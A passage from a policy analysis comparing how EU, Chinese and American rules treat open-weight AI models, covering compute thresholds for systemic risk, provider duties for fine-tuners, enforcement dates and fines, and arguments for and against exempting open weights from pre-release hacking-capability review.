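A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities are great enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue to the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold does.

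The guidelines also set a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model that can generate text counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The table applies both thresholds to code models and assumes that each model has a qualifying licence.

| Model | Training operations | Class | Duties if the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 9.3 × 10²² | Probably not general-purpose | None of those above |
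| OpenCoder | 1.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Copyright policy and training summary |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Copyright policy and training summary |
| An invented 2026 frontier code model | 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | All the duties |

StarCoder falls just below the threshold. Its extra training on 35 billion tokens of Python adds 6 × 15.5 billion × 35 billion, or 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, bringing the total to 9.6 × 10²². A similar model trained on 5% more data would exceed the threshold, although its makers could still argue that a model that only writes code is too narrow to be general-purpose.

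The invented model is five times over the upper threshold but still within the limit of 10²⁶ operations that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models. Its developer would not get any exemption for publishing the weights under the MIT licence. The developer could still publish them, but would first have to assess and mitigate the risks.

It is harder to tell whether GLM-5.3 crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It uses about 40 billion weights for each token, so initial training on text alone would reach that threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, an earlier model with the same number of active weights, which works out at 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If GLM-5.3's base had a similar amount of training, the model could be below the threshold unless its later training was very large. Z.ai hasn't said how much compute the later training took.

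Companies that modify someone else's model can have duties too. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its own training uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. Cursor's further training made up 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, almost six times as much as the Kimi K2.5 base took. Cursor would therefore count as a provider, and it couldn't claim the open-source exemption because it doesn't release Composer's weights. A start-up that fine-tunes a large model on hospital software would almost certainly stay far below a third.

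These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as OpenCoder and DeepSeek-V3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 sought to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

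The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a recall. For a hosted model, a recall would work much as the American shutdown did. For open weights, it would mostly stop the developer and European websites from distributing more copies.

### China

China doesn't appear to have a rule that specifically bans publishing model weights or requires a licence to do so. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company that runs a public chatbot may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and it is responsible for what the chatbot produces. The rules don't cover research that doesn't reach the Chinese public. Publishing weights for download may not count as offering a service, but anyone who uses them to build a public service in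 China has to follow the rules.

China's official policy has favoured open models. Its action plan for global AI governance, from July 2025, called for more international open-source cooperation. But a safety framework published under government guidance that September warned that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can adapt such models.

The companies themselves seem to have decided to hold models back. Z.ai gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and nobody has reported an order from Beijing. Alibaba withheld the weights of its 3.7-generation flagship and then published those of the next one, which looks more like a commercial choice than the result of a national rule.

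Chinese state media have been clearer about American restrictions. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who say that a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress. Their view concerns what Washington should do and doesn't show whether Beijing would let a Chinese company publish a much more dangerous model.

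### Whether open weights should be exempt from review

Supporters of the American exemption worry most about competition. Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain from rules that burden developers of free models, though Sacks, a venture capitalist, may have interests of his own. A review that covered only American open models would also leave out the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. If it delayed an American model by three months, many users would download a Chinese one instead.

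Review is also harder on small developers. A university or a non-profit such as Ai2 can't afford a team to negotiate with the NSA about a classified test, and it can't check in advance whether its model will pass.

If the American government forbade a developer to publish model weights, the developer would certainly argue that the ban violated its right to free speech. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to publish encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. The argument is weaker for weights than for Bernstein's program, because no person wrote them and few people could learn anything by reading them.

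The case against the exemption is that it covers open-weight releases, which are the hardest to undo, so only testing before release can change the outcome. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after the weights were out, when it could only warn people.

The exemption also matters less often than its supporters suggest. The framework is meant to cover only models with leading hacking ability, so an American open-weight model that is six months behind wouldn't qualify for review even without the exemption. The exemption makes a difference only when an American developer is about to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, which is when a test would be most useful.

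A developer with a model like that could avoid review by publishing the weights. Few companies would give away a leading model just to save 30 days, but it is odd that the rules are lighter for publishing weights, which is harder to reverse.

Instead of banning a model after testing it, the government could use the 30 days to warn browser makers and operating-system developers about what the model can do, then let its developer decide whether to release it. This would be less of a burden than a licence. The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 showed that this can also work with foreign companies, though neither government had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

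The EU avoids part of the problem by applying lighter rules to most open models and withdrawing the exemption from the largest. Its weakness is that it judges danger mainly by compute. GLM-5.3 may have come within a few percentage points of Mythos Preview at building exploits without reaching the EU's compute threshold. The American test of hacking ability is a better guide to that danger, but the American framework doesn't apply it to open-weight models.
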